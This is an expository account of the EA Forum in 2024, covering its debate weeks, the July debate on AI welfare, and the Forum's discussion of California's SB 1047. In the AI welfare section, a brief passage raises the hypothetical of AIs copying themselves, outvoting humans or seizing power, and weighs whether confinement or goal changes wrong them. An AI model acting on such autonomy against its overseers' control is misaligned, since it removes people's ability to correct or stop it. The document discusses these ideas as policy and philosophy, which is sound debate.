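# The EA Forum in 2024: debate weeks, AI welfare, SB 1047 and the Donation Election

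## The Forum, its staff and the debate-week slider

The EA Forum is a public discussion website for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and argument, and then do it. People in the movement group the world's problems into broad cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare and the safety of artificial intelligence, and much of their writing is about which areas more money and careers should go to. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that also organises the movement's conferences, runs the site and employs its staff.

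In 2024 the staff tried a new kind of event, the debate week. They put one statement at the top of the front page, invited posts about it, and let every user mark a position between "disagree" and "agree". The July debate week was about the welfare of AI systems, and the October one compared animal welfare with global health. The year ended with a season of posts and votes about donations. Meanwhile, users argued about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and about how far EA and AI safety still belonged together.

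Anyone can read the site or open an account and write. A post is an article with its own page and comment thread. A quick take is shorter and rougher, closer to a social media message. Readers vote posts, quick takes and comments up or down, and the score is called karma. The front page favours recent items with high karma, so early votes bring an item more readers and then more votes. Users can cast strong votes, and votes from users with more karma count for more. Comments have separate buttons for agreement, so a reader can mark a comment as both useful and mistaken. In practice, some people downvote what they disagree with. The prompt for karma votes used to ask how much the reader liked the contribution overall. In 2025 the staff changed it to "Is this a valuable contribution?", as Sarah Cheng, who then ran the site, reported in *EA Forum update (June 2025)*.

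### The fall in usage

Monthly users peaked at 5,509 in November 2022, when FTX collapsed. FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. Publicity for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had probably already raised the number that summer, and the scandal raised it further. By November 2024, monthly users had fallen 35%, to 3,561. That was still more than in early 2022, so one could read the decline as a return to normal.

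Cheng, a software engineer who took charge of the Forum in late August 2024, thought there was more to it. In *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025), she argued that the team had put the software ahead of the community. When the team grew in late 2022, it hired mostly engineers and product staff, and it judged itself by monthly users, clicks and time on the page. Speeding up page loading and similar work improved those numbers less than the team expected. Cheng came to think that the real bottleneck was the quality of what people wrote and how the Forum felt to them. She shifted the team's work towards attracting authors and running events, and dropped work on the wiki, the user directory and a mobile app.

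She argued for keeping the Forum because a movement needs common knowledge, which requires a place where people can argue in public and know that others have seen the argument. She cited one survey figure, from 2022, when 36% of highly engaged respondents said the online community was important in getting them involved. She also conceded that if the Forum, the EA subreddit and EA Twitter all started from zero, she would not be confident of choosing the Forum. But she thought it was easier to improve an existing place than to build a new one.

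A commenter named Jason replied that the wider mood probably explained the decline better than anything the team had done. People had more reason to propose ambitious projects when money was plentiful, he argued, and critics had more hope of winning reforms just after FTX collapsed. Another commenter pointed out that applications to EA Global, CEA's main conference series, had also fallen, from 5,988 in 2022 to 3,460 in 2024 (42%), and the Forum's software is very unlikely to have caused that drop.

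Cheng replied that the events team had cut its spending when funding shrank, which made the comparison less reliable. She also thought, though she wasn't sure, that traffic was still growing at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that sends many readers to the Forum. But 80,000 Hours aims largely at newcomers, as another commenter pointed out, while the Forum serves people already in the movement and so suffers more when the movement shrinks or morale drops. Jason's explanation for the fall seems stronger. Cheng's policy did not depend on her being right about the cause, though, since the staff could influence the writing on the Forum even if they could do very little about the movement's mood.

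Users also complained about the writing. Several found the site too solemn, or its standards intimidating. One felt that organisations dropped in to publish an announcement and then left. Another complained that ten pages defending an obvious thesis earned more karma than half a page introducing a new idea. This user's example was a suggestion to sue OpenAI for violating its charter, which included an argument but earned only 4 karma as a comment nested under someone else's quick take. About a week later, a different user suggested a lawsuit over OpenAI's for-profit conversion in a quick take, without an argument, and earned 173. The example doesn't support the complaint well. A reply in the same thread noted that a quick take is much easier to find than a nested comment, and that early votes attract more votes.

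### How the debate week came about

CEA had hosted a debate before, but without a poll, so readers who wanted to register a view had to write a comment or a post. In March 2023 about 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed a letter asking AI companies to pause training AI systems. That September Ben West (2023), in *Debate series*, invited a group of authors to argue on the Forum about whether to push for a pause. He borrowed the format loosely from Cato Unbound, an online magazine built around a lead essay and invited responses. David Manheim wrote on how a pause could work and Nora Belrose on its risks. The AI Pause Debate produced 29 posts, 17 of them above 50 karma, a level at which a post is very likely to make the Forum's weekly digest. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, observed that the participants could not agree on what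 "pause" meant, or on whether one was possible.

At an online retreat in early 2024, Forum staff developed the idea of adding a poll. Toby Tremlett, the Forum's content manager, ran the resulting events. He wanted long comment threads in which people changed their minds, and posts written in response to other posts.

Tremlett (2024) published the rules two weeks ahead in *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)*. A banner across the front page showed the statement "AI welfare should be an EA priority" and a line running from disagreement to agreement. Users could place their icon anywhere on the line and move it as often as they liked during the week. Votes were public, under the user's name. The banner hid other users' icons until the user clicked "view results", so that people could decide before seeing how others had voted. But they could also look first, so the final votes are not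 a set of independent judgements.

When a user moved their icon, the software prompted them to name the posts that had influenced them. Each post they named earned points based on how far the icon had moved, but only a user's largest move counted for any one post. The Forum used the totals to compile a table of "most influential posts". A second slider appeared inside posts, and readers who changed their vote there automatically credited the post they were reading.

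Tremlett aimed for 50 participants, and nearly 560 people voted. He also hoped that 25 people would move their icon by at least a quarter of the line, and *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective* (2024) reports that 53 did, a little under a tenth of the voters. This is a rough measure of persuasion, because it leaves out anyone who changed their mind while reading the posts and then voted once, and it can include people who moved their icon only because they had misread the statement.

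The influence table failed, with only 30 users citing any post and Tremlett's own announcement in second place. There were also so many voters that their icons piled up, making it hard to see the distribution or pick out individuals. The week did not noticeably raise total time spent on the site, though a controversy in June had inflated the figures just before it.

A user called Leo found a deeper problem. Tremlett had defined "priority" as 5% of the movement's unrestricted money and talent. Someone who favoured 3% would look like an opponent of the whole cause if they voted at the far left of the line, and might seem to half-accept 5% if they voted nearer the middle. Leo suggested a slider for the percentage itself. Tremlett advised treating a half-agreement as some figure below 5% and explaining it in the discussion thread, which he had to open by hand on the second day.

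### The October version and after

For the October debate week, Tremlett replaced the crowd of icons with a histogram and chose a more precise question: where an extra $100 million would do more good (*Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week (Oct 7-13)*, 2024). The larger change was a prompt that let voters write a short explanation, which other users saw when they hovered over the voter's icon. The software also copied the explanation into a discussion thread, where anyone could reply. Of the 564 people who voted, 146 left a comment, which is a lot for a site where most people only read.

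The votes the team published afterwards range from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/28 (0, 0.036, 0.071 and so on). This gives 29 possible positions, compared with five or seven in an ordinary survey question, and is probably more precise than most people's opinions on the matter.

Users had mixed reactions to the new thread. On the *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* page, one user regretted spending much of their baby's first birthday arguing with strangers and disliked getting so many "disagree" marks. Another liked the combination of votes and discussion, and expected a tally of opinion to help the movement coordinate.

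Existential Choices Debate Week followed on 17–23 March 2025. Users had to say whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of human extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. The slider worked as it had in October, but the numbers were very different.

| | AI welfare, July 2024 | Animals vs global health, October 2024 | Existential choices, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
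| Votes | 559 | 564 | 370 |
| Posts | 29 | 25 | 14 |
| Posts above 50 karma | 7 | 17 | 3 |
| Comments on those posts | 221 | 814 | 457 |
| Share of all time spent on the site, event week plus the next two | 4.9% | 17.8% | 4.1% |

October's debate week combined the comment prompt with a familiar dispute. The March week kept the prompt but asked a much more abstract question, which Tremlett found hard to word, and its share of readers' time fell back to the July level. The choice of topic seems to matter more than the slider. A symposium in March did succeed, drawing 145 comments on a single post. MacAskill and other invited guests answered comments live during a fixed period.

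In *jackva's quick takes*, the user jackva also objected to the March topic in principle. Jackva saw little use in settling the question, because few projects predictably serve one of the two aims and not the other, and worried that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would make the movement look out of touch. That worry is hard to assess, since debate weeks seldom get coverage outside the movement. The doubt about usefulness is more serious, because the event was meant to help people decide what to do.

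In spring 2025 the staff let any user put a slider poll in a post, comment or quick take. The Forum's *DIY Debate Week* (2025) promoted the feature from 28 April to 4 May. Users polled one another on whether votes from high-karma accounts should count for more, whether critics should warn an organisation before publishing, and whether members should elect some of EA's leaders.

Tremlett let users choose the topic of the next official debate week as a reward for raising $15,000 for the Donation Election fund. In *Propose a debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) asked for a statement that would split the Forum and on which the average reader had no knee-jerk opinion. He thought the October 2024 week had come close to too much agreement. Users voted on ten suggestions. The third-placed entry became the topic, and Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, cited his earlier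 caveat about legal and practical limits on what CEA could host.

The draft statement held that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can) goes well for humans, it will "probably" go well for animals. Tremlett (2026), in *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week*, defined "probably" as 70%. A commenter named Zach pointed out that this made a sliding scale pointless, because someone who put the chance at 60% would simply disagree and someone at 80% would simply agree. He proposed a probability scale from 0 to 100%, much as Leo had proposed a percentage scale in 2024. Tremlett preferred a fix that needed no new code and dropped "probably" from the statement. The week ran from 23 to 29 March 2026, again with a live symposium.

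### A smaller team

The staff shrank as the events multiplied. The Forum once had the equivalent of about five full-time staff. Cheng put the figure at 3.5 in January 2025 and 2.5 that June, when the Forum cost about $600,000 a year. The number fell to about two by the end of 2025 and a little over 1.5 in 2026. The main reason was CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, which emphasized getting more people involved in EA. Cheng had expected to spend 2025 building up the Forum's community, but her team ended up working on newsletters, websites and a job board.

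The team also considered more drastic savings. In *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum* (2025), Cheng discussed stopping all new engineering, letting the site become a noticeboard for organisations, or closing it and sending everyone to Reddit. She found only the engineering freeze plausible. She thought a noticeboard would lose the strong writers, and with them the habit of holding organisations to account in public, while saving only about three salaries.

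One commenter on Cheng's June update divided the Forum's daily cost by its roughly 240 hours of daily use and got $6.17 per hour of reading and writing. The commenter argued that few users would pay that much, so CEA should spend less. A second commenter objected that the benefit goes to the people whom readers later help, and estimated it at $400 or more per hour in their own case, using assumptions they called arrogant. Neither figure measures what an additional staff member achieves.

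The cuts are better evidence on that. Usage fell for most of 2024, levelled off around October and held roughly steady through 2025, while staff time kept falling. In January 2025 Cheng had guessed, with low confidence, that the team was already too small to sustain the site's value. Measured by traffic, that guess looks wrong so far. The usage figures don't measure the quality of discussion. They also don't show that Cheng's turn to community building stopped the decline, since usage levelled off within weeks of her taking over.

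By mid-2026 the site had less than one full-time engineer. In *EA Forum Update* (2026), Ollie Etherington explained that the old code, shared with the rationalist discussion site LessWrong, was slow to change and expensive to host. He began replacing it, starting with the front page and the post page, which together with a few minor pages account for a little over 80% of traffic. He expected the rest to take 12 to 18 months.

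Cheng left CEA for 80,000 Hours in the second half of 2026. By then she preferred a smaller, healthier Forum to a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet, and she wanted moderators to be able to reject weak posts, as LessWrong's do. Tremlett took over the Forum and its moderation. That August he had run a week on "cluelessness" (the worry that nobody can weigh the long-run effects of their actions), built around a competition for critiques. He also hoped to hire another content manager.

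## Should AI welfare be a priority? The debate of July 2024

AI welfare means the possible wellbeing of AI systems, and work to protect it. It matters only if some AI systems are, or will become, moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. From 1 to 7 July 2024, Forum users debated the statement "AI welfare should be an EA priority". In his announcement, Tremlett asked them not to spend too much of the week on whether AI could ever be sentient. He hoped they would argue about the merits of the cause given that nobody knows the answer.

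### What 5% would have meant

The footnote that set the 5% threshold covered only money and people free to move between causes, and it gave no deadline. One commenter, reading it as a plan for the following year or so, calculated that funders would have to find about $10 million worth of projects by the end of 2025, 18 months away. Someone could believe the field was badly underfunded and still doubt that it could spend that much so soon. The commenter added that people could have raised the same doubt about pandemic prevention or AI governance in their early days.

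A user called JWS, who wrote the week's most prominent critical post, got a much larger figure. JWS used an estimate that EA funding totalled $980.8 million in 2023, which makes 5% about $49 million a year. Animal welfare, an established cause, received about $54 million. For talent, JWS took 5% of the 8,983 people who had pledged to give part of their income to charity, which came to about 449 people working mainly on AI welfare. A commenter who had helped survey the movement objected that most of those people would never take an EA job. The commenter instead started from roughly 1,300 staff at EA organisations and put 5% at about 67 people.

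So voters who had read the footnote could still disagree at least fivefold about the amount of money and more than sixfold about the number of people. Others had not based their votes on the footnote. One admitted to JWS that they had only considered whether the cause deserved more effort in general. Another leaned towards "moderately disagree" while wanting at least 2% of the movement's resources to go to AI welfare, which is about $20 million a year on JWS's figures. This person's position was close to that of Leo's hypothetical supporter of 3%, who could fairly vote "strongly disagree".

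### The case for starting now

Much of the argument for the proposition rested on scale. *Digital Minds*, by Andreas Mogensen, Bradford Saad and Patrick Butlin (2024), defined a digital mind as a conscious individual whose mental states come from computation on inorganic hardware, where "conscious" means that there is something it is like to be that individual. Such minds are impossible on some theories, and the three philosophers disagreed about how plausible those theories are. They thought existing systems were probably not conscious, but cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested a 5–10% chance for the language models of 2023 and at least 25% for systems arriving within a decade.

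If conscious software proved useful, companies could copy it, and digital minds might soon outnumber people. They might also run much faster than brains and fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. Mogensen and colleagues feared that people would treat digital minds as tools even if most sincerely cared about them, as happened with farmed animals. They also noted that society could make the opposite mistake and waste a great deal of effort on programs that feel nothing.

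Their post asked for research and didn't defend a particular share of the budget. They wanted better tests for consciousness that examine how a system works inside, because behaviour can mislead. They also wanted work on whether consciousness requires a living body, and on rules for labs that might create conscious systems. The hardest problem was probably valence, meaning whether an experience feels good or bad. They found few theories developed enough to yield a test for it in a machine, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to spend money on AI welfare soon. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* (2024) doubted that people could ever know what makes a digital mind happy or sad.

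In the same thread, the economist Philip Trammell worried, on utilitarian grounds, that the future could be very comfortable for humans but contain only a small part of its potential value, because nobody bothered to create large numbers of happy artificial minds. He thought this loss was probably larger than the harm from tools that suffer by accident, since nobody would be trying to maximise that suffering. He still thought the accidental suffering was worth a lot of effort, and compared it to factory farming, which is hard to replace once people are used to eating meat but is less widespread in India, where Hinduism has long discouraged meat.

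Another user replied that everything depends on how much of the universe our descendants fill with computers. Trammell disagreed, at least when comparing ways to improve the long-term future. If the expected value of the future is *p* × *f* × *N*, where *p* is the chance that civilisation survives, *f* is the fraction of resources that goes to happy minds, and *N* is the size of the future, then raising either *p* or *f* by 1% of its current value does the same amount of good, however large *N* is. The size of the future therefore can't settle whether to work on survival or on AI welfare. That choice depends on how much a dollar spent today can change *p* or *f*, and Trammell said he had almost no idea which projects would be best or how cost-effective they would be.

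Robert Long's *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* (2024) presented the views of Shulman, a researcher who had written about digital minds with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Shulman expected AIs eventually to make up nearly all the members of society. He put less weight on whether AIs are conscious than on whether they have desires that others can respect or frustrate. But he thought campaigning for AI welfare was premature, because campaigners didn't yet know what to ask for and the public would take the issue more seriously once AI was more capable. He wanted some people to do research and build expertise. He pointed out that a strict rule against any risk of harming AIs would effectively ban AI research, since developers constantly create and delete copies of their models.

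Kyle Fish was already working with Long on research and on talks with leading AI labs about AI moral patienthood. He had been exploring the subject since the previous autumn and had a couple of years' worth of projects lined up. Part of his case was that decency called for considering the interests of a new kind of being before creating it in large numbers. He also expected AI welfare to become a major public concern, and did not expect people to reason about it well by default. He still ranked alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, well above AI welfare. He wanted AI welfare to grow to about 5% of the resources going into AI safety. Within EA, that is much less than the 5% of all resources specified in the footnote.

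### Displacing other causes, or waiting

JWS wrote on the last day, annoyed that hardly anyone had defended the proposition under debate. Money for AI welfare would have to come from other causes, which were already helping beings who certainly exist, with results that people could check. JWS thought that taking roughly $49 million and 450 people from those causes required a strong case, but found mostly claims that AIs *might* soon matter or that the future *might* be mostly digital. JWS objected that a similar precautionary argument could be made about almost anything. JWS was happy to fund Long and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, but not hundreds of research assistants for them.

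Derek Shiller, a philosopher at the research charity Rethink Priorities, conceded much of this. He wrote that the field had neither the trained people nor a clear enough strategy to absorb $50 million a year, and that spending that much could easily make things worse. But he rejected the demand for a detailed story of how the work would help. He argued that preparing for an AI catastrophe makes sense even though nobody has a very clear account of how AI would cause one. He wished some people had lobbied against intensive animal farming in the 1930s, before it became entrenched. JWS was not persuaded, and compared the appeal to act before it was too late to fears in 2008 that the CERN particle collider would create a black hole.

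Shiller's reply supports having a small group of specialists, which JWS did not oppose. Neither defended spending 5% immediately. A commenter also noticed that nobody had even roughly estimated how much suffering a dollar spent on AI welfare could prevent, compared with a dollar spent against factory farming. Without such an estimate, it is hard to see how the proposition could have won on near-term grounds.

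Other users argued that the problem could wait. One wrote that later generations will understand AI better and can correct most of the mistakes made now, whereas nobody can undo extinction. A second user answered that training experts takes years, and that people who join a public discussion at the start have more influence on it. The first user expected later discussions and saw no reason to think that the initial one would be decisive.

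Zach Stein-Perlman made a numerical case for waiting. He estimated that if humanity survives and spreads through space, the computation available could be worth far more than 10<sup>60</sup> happy human lives. He valued the near-term suffering of AIs at far less than 10<sup>20</sup> lives. By these estimates, even a tiny improvement in humanity's chance of survival outweighs all near-term AI suffering. He concluded that ordinary AI safety work is also the best way to help digital minds in the long run, because people will have plenty of time to study the welfare of digital minds before deciding what to do with the universe.

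Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the weak point in his argument is the assumption that early attitudes to AI won't become permanent. His critics described several ways they could. A small group could gain control of very powerful AI and shape the future around its own values, without ever considering AI welfare. Rival powers could race into space and learn how to send out probes before working out what the probes should do. Stein-Perlman replied that leaders with superintelligent advisers would be unlikely to choose so badly. One user answered that obedient advisers help only with what leaders ask for, and confident leaders may not ask whether they are right. Another doubted that such advisers would be good at philosophy.

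These replies weaken the argument for waiting, because such a lock-in only has to be likely enough to justify a few careers. The replies give much weaker support for 5%. The user who had argued the point about hasty governments voted only slightly towards "agree", and thought that many more resources should go to making sure humanity takes its time over such decisions.

### Safety, rights and consciousness

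Lucius Caviola, who studies attitudes to digital minds, asked whether protecting AIs would make humans less safe. Protecting AIs from suffering would not necessarily do so, but giving them the right to own property, copy themselves or vote could. AIs that owned their labour might lower human incomes, and AIs that could copy themselves might soon outvote everyone else. Safety measures such as confining AIs or altering their goals could also wrong the AIs if they are moral patients that want to be free.

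Caviola doubted that building AIs that enjoy serving people would solve the problem. Developers may not be able to control what AIs want so precisely, and many customers may prefer companions with real desires of their own. Under some moral theories, it would also be wrong to create contented servants, much as most people would object to breeding humans for the role. He found slowing AI development the most promising measure for both goals, though he noted the strong economic pressure against it and the risk that the United States would fall behind China.

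A commenter under Caviola's post was drafting an academic paper on the same conflict. The journal *Philosophical Studies* later accepted *AI Welfare Risks*, which argues that restrictions on behaviour and some training methods could harm near-future AIs, and proposes three policies for labs. Another commenter quoted Shulman, who thinks the two aims often coincide because an AI that seized power might create and mistreat other AIs for its own purposes, just as humans created factory farming.

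The conflict seemed vivid to the half a dozen or so people at a reading group inspired by the debate week. When the organiser described an AI that might be developing sentience, almost everyone wanted to destroy the computer immediately. The group couldn't think of a way for an AI to show that it deserved moral concern without also showing that it was dangerous.

In his own post, Shiller asked whether consciousness matters as much as most people assume. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which scientists discover a civilisation of robots with families, art and plans but no inner experience. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its mother begs for its life. Shiller thought most people would feel compelled to grant the robots basic rights. One commenter said they would dissect the child if they were certain that neither robot felt anything,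 but added that such certainty would be very hard to get.

Shiller also gave a more theoretical reason. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious when its separate parts share information through a central hub. If that is all consciousness is, it seems odd for moral worth to depend on having a hub instead of some other wiring. People also care about things they will never experience, such as how their children fare after their death. He was somewhat drawn to the opposite view, since an achievement or a satisfied desire seems to matter less if nobody experiences it, but he couldn't find a good justification for that intuition.

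Society could make a serious mistake either by filling the future with unconscious minds whose lives are worth nothing or by neglecting minds that matter even though they aren't conscious. Shiller suspected that intuition would settle whether unconscious minds matter. If he is right, waiting for smarter advisers is less safe than Stein-Perlman supposed, because the advisers would have no decisive argument to correct a bad intuition once people had built institutions around it.

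### The votes

The debate week easily beat its targets for turnout and changed votes. Tremlett also found that users spent 127 hours on its posts in those seven days, or 11.6% of all their time on the site.

It is much harder to say whether the Forum agreed with the statement. Tremlett published a rough chart of the final votes and called them "quite nicely distributed", but he gave no mean. A mean would not have helped much, because people interpreted the 5% so differently. But by voting, hundreds of users took a public position on a subject that few people worked on.

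The posts are also a poor guide to opinion, because six of the seven most popular came from people Tremlett had approached beforehand. The exception was JWS's post against the proposition, which has a score of 64 on the EA Forum's *AI Welfare Debate Week (2024)* page, compared with 87 for the post by Mogensen and colleagues. One EA-aligned organisation asked Tremlett for the public voting data to help with its fundraising.

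### Money and jobs after the debate

The largest funder had stepped back shortly before the debate. Open Philanthropy distributed most of its money on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and that by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It said its leaders had spread themselves too thin. Good Ventures did not mention digital minds in its statement, but Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, did so on 14 June, four days before Tremlett announced the debate. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) listed research on the moral patienthood of digital minds as a possible new area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund.

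Berger described a refusal to expand, though Forum users often called this an exit. Moskovitz said in the comments that such work also harmed EA's reputation, because it encouraged people to think that worries about AI safety were about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He was glad for others to fund it, and by June 2025 Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund were offering research fellowships on digital sentience (*EA Organization Updates*, 2025). On 1 October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds, though Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which of its programmes should handle it.

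Fish joined the AI company Anthropic as its first full-time researcher on AI welfare, as Transformer reported in *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* (2024). The news came out in November, on the same day as a report he had co-written, which grew out of early research funded by Anthropic. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argued that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. Robust agency means roughly the ability to pursue goals through states such as beliefs and desires, and on some moral theories it is enough for moral status even without consciousness. Shulman and Shiller had raised that possibility in July.

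The report's modest recommendations were that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, prepare policies for treating those systems appropriately, and put one person in charge. Transformer also noted that Google DeepMind was advertising for a researcher on machine consciousness, and that the report thanked two OpenAI employees.

The field has stayed small. Eleos AI, a research nonprofit that Long founded, had three people when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in November 2025. A more recent Forum post gave a guess that AI welfare receives 50 to 100 times less money than AI safety, or 1–2%, short of the 5% that Fish had wanted in 2024. The post described the labs as relatively receptive, but predicted that they would become less so as AI earns more and concessions to its welfare cost more. It recommended recruiting people and securing small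 measures now, such as letting AI systems leave a conversation, and putting off most of the hard technical and philosophical work until better AI can help with it.

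## SB 1047 and the ties between effective altruism and AI safety

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have made the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes, and would have let the state sue them if they didn't. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses passed it by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of the Forum users who wrote about the bill supported it. Opponents attacked it as a product of effective altruism, a movement that many people in AI safety were already distancing themselves from.

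### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million. When the bill reached the Assembly in June, nobody knew of an existing model that large, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

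The bill was about "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

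Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included a testing procedure. The developer would have to publish the plan, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. It would have to run the tests before releasing the model, and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The bill would also protect whistleblowers and require operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

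The bill required companies to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, but did not prescribe particular tests. A court could compare a company's safety plan with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. If a violation caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages, which would far exceed the penalty if a model had caused a $500 million disaster.

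### Conditional support on the Forum

In May a Forum user who had spent about four hours on the bill and the write-up called it "pretty good and reasonable", provided that the legislature fixed some definitions and the state enforced the bill sensibly. The bill then had a "limited duty exemption", which freed a developer from almost all obligations if it could show that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. The user expected this exemption to matter a lot, because the next generation of models would probably use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training without being dangerous. A company could claim the exemption before training by showing that its model would be weaker than one already exempt. The user guessed that only about three frontier companies would need to do the full safety work, and that others could rely on their results.

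The post also pointed out a loophole. The bill did not clearly distinguish a new model from a modified copy of an old one, so a company could train an existing model for ten times as long and call the result a derivative. The user proposed a limit of 25% additional computation or cost. They also wanted to drop a clause that covered smaller models if they were expected to perform as well as a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model from 2024. The final bill dropped that clause and set the fine-tuning threshold at 30% of the main one. There is no sign that legislators got either idea from the Forum, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had also complained about derivatives.

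The user's greatest doubts were about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Critics often said the bill banned open models above the size threshold. The user replied that it only prevented the open release of models with hazardous capabilities, which seemed a fair tradeoff because nobody can recall a model after release. But they thought the bill defined "hazardous" too broadly. They suggested reserving the strictest rules for models that could, for example, help a small team kill more than a million people, or double the speed of a competent group of hackers. They also worried that officials would interpret the rules too strictly, or that companies would claim exemptions after sloppy tests.

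In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption. The user thought this would raise costs without improving safety, and became less sure about the bill, but still expected it to do more good than harm. The committee told open-source developers not to fear a "kill switch", a common worry, because a company only had to be able to shut down copies it controlled. But developers still faced the main difficulty of considering what other people might do with a cheaply modified copy, which is much harder to predict when anyone can download the model.

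### The August amendments

On 12 August, *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!* (Elmore and De Simone, 2024) asked Forum users to lobby for the bill before a hearing three days later. The post earned 102 karma. Elmore and De Simone wrote that the bill was in danger of failing or being weakened because of lobbying and misinformation by large technology companies. A version on LessWrong, *Tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, blamed the lobbying and misinformation for the bill being "stalled" in committee. A reader there called this extremely misleading, because California holds back every bill with a significant cost until it has prepared the budget.

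The bill passed the committee with substantial amendments. A journalist who had covered the bill for *The Nation* explained them the next day in a Forum post that received 140 karma. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the weaker "reasonable care", and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties just because a company had neglected its safety duties.

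The last of these changes largely met the main request of Anthropic, the only major AI company to offer support in return for amendments. Anthropic wanted companies to design their own precautions and face liability if poor ones contributed to a catastrophe. It did not get everything it asked for, as the bill kept mandatory audits, identity checks by cloud providers, and strong protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic later concluded that the bill was good on balance.

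The journalist argued that the change to penalties weakened the bill less than it seemed to, since company lawyers would probably insist on compliance anyway. The final text supports this view, because it let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. One commenter thought the state should not be able to sue before any damage occurred. Another replied that drunk driving is illegal even when the driver hits nobody. The first commenter also complained, incorrectly, that the amendments had removed the bill's whistleblower protections.

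The journalist doubted that Governor Newsom would sign the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had just asked him to veto it, and the legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979. Forecasters on Metaculus gave the bill a 40% chance at about that time. In September ThomasW (2024), an employee of one of the bill's sponsors, posted *How You Can Support SB 1047*, which asked Forum users to write to Newsom.

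Most of the detailed argument about the bill happened outside the EA Forum, which served more as a place to explain the bill briefly and recruit supporters. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* went through the amended text and stressed that companies spending less than the dollar thresholds would be almost untouched unless the legislature passed another law. On LessWrong, readers of the guide debated whether a governor could use the bill to shut down a chatbot over an offensive political image. One imagined Newsom calling the image a catastrophe, and another answered that a court would not easily find $500 million of damage in it. LessWrong also had posts on Anthropic's proposed amendments and on the bill's purpose.

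### The veto and SB 53

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised it for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was deployed in a risky setting.

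The complaint about small models has some force. The May post had suggested that better algorithms could make a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations hazardous. State officials could have lowered the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million threshold, so the law would not have covered dangerous models that cost less. The complaint about basic uses is weaker. A model that answers customer-service questions may also be able to help someone build a weapon, and its developer can't rely on customers to use it only for customer service. Mowshowitz made a similar argument in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, adding that nobody could enforce limits on use once a developer had built an unsafe system.

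The reaction on the Forum was small. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* (Larks, 2024), a link to the news, earned 39 karma. The user huw asked whether Newsom meant what he wrote in his veto message or had given in to lobbying. The message can't settle that, but Newsom had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month, so he was not against all AI regulation. In *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist future AI legislation*, ThomasW (2024) asked readers to express their disappointment publicly, so that politicians would expect a backlash for opposing the next bill. That post earned 38 karma.

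The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that Newsom announced a group of experts along with the veto. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around those ideas. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" in the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

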